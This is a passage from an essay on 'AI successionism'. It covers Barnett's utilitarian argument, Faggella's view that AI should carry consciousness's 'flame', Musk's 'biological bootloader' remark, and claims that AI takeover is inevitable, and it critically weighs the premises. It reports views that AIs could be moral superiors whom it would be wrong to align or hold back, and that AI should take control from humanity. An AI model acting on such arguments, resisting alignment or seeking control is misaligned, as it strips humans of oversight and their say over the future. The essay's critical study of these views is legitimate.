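Some readers replied that if AIs are mainly powerful planners, they may have no use for joy or consciousness, and a universe full of them could be worth nothing. Another reader suggested that humans should stay in control for now, since they could still create other beings later if that proved to be good. Barnett answered that this assumes there is something special about what humans would choose.

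Barnett's argument leaves a total utilitarian uncertain whether a human future or an AI future would be better. That is much weaker than claiming the AI future would be better, so the argument doesn't establish P5. He also thinks human extinction would be terrible, mainly because everyone alive would be killed, and he considers work on aligning AI with human preferences clearly valuable for people who already exist.

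### People who welcome AI successors

In 2025 and 2026 a debate began about "AI successionists", people who want AI to take over from humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for a new humanism to oppose them. Émile Torres, a critic of the movement, quotes Vox's definition in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026). By this definition, successionists think that AIs could become our moral superiors and that it would therefore be wrong to hold them back or align them with human values.

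Their best-known advocate is Daniel Faggella. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a newsletter introducing the Vox article, describes a talk in which he called consciousness a flame and humanity the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of bliss and moral value we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? Shapiro (2026), who disagrees with him, reports in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella also believes we have a duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside.

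Faggella's argument and the replacement argument share the goal of creating more value than humans can supply. But he hopes for minds richer than ours, not creatures that are easy to satisfy, and a one-second creature would be poorly suited to carrying his flame. Humans could also step aside without anyone being killed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly oppose the torment and destruction of humans, though their position still allows a digital species to replace us.

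In October 2026, Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has no further function. Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took this as support for replacing our species. The post gives no reason why that would be good and doesn't mention well-being.

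Torres objects to the word "successionism" because it leaves out people who reject AI successors but still want a new species to take over from biological humans. These people hope to become that species themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Their own survival matters to them, whereas on the total view it makes no difference whether the happy minds of the future used to be us.

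Other people expect humans to hand over control to AI but don't want humans to disappear. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who thinks a superintelligent AI will inevitably rule us. He doesn't prefer this outcome but considers it much better than everyone dying. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people in AI safety support a handover. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has denied that he or the company supports one, but Williams argues that his writings suggest otherwise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in May 2026 that his company wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them", as Torres reports in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026).

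*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such ideas may spread, whatever their merits, because people find the risks of AI painful to think about and are relieved to believe that replacement would be heroic, desirable or at least inevitable. This is a reason to examine the arguments carefully, but it doesn't refute them. Believing that replacement is inevitable doesn't support P6, since people can expect to lose control of the world without having a duty to give it up.
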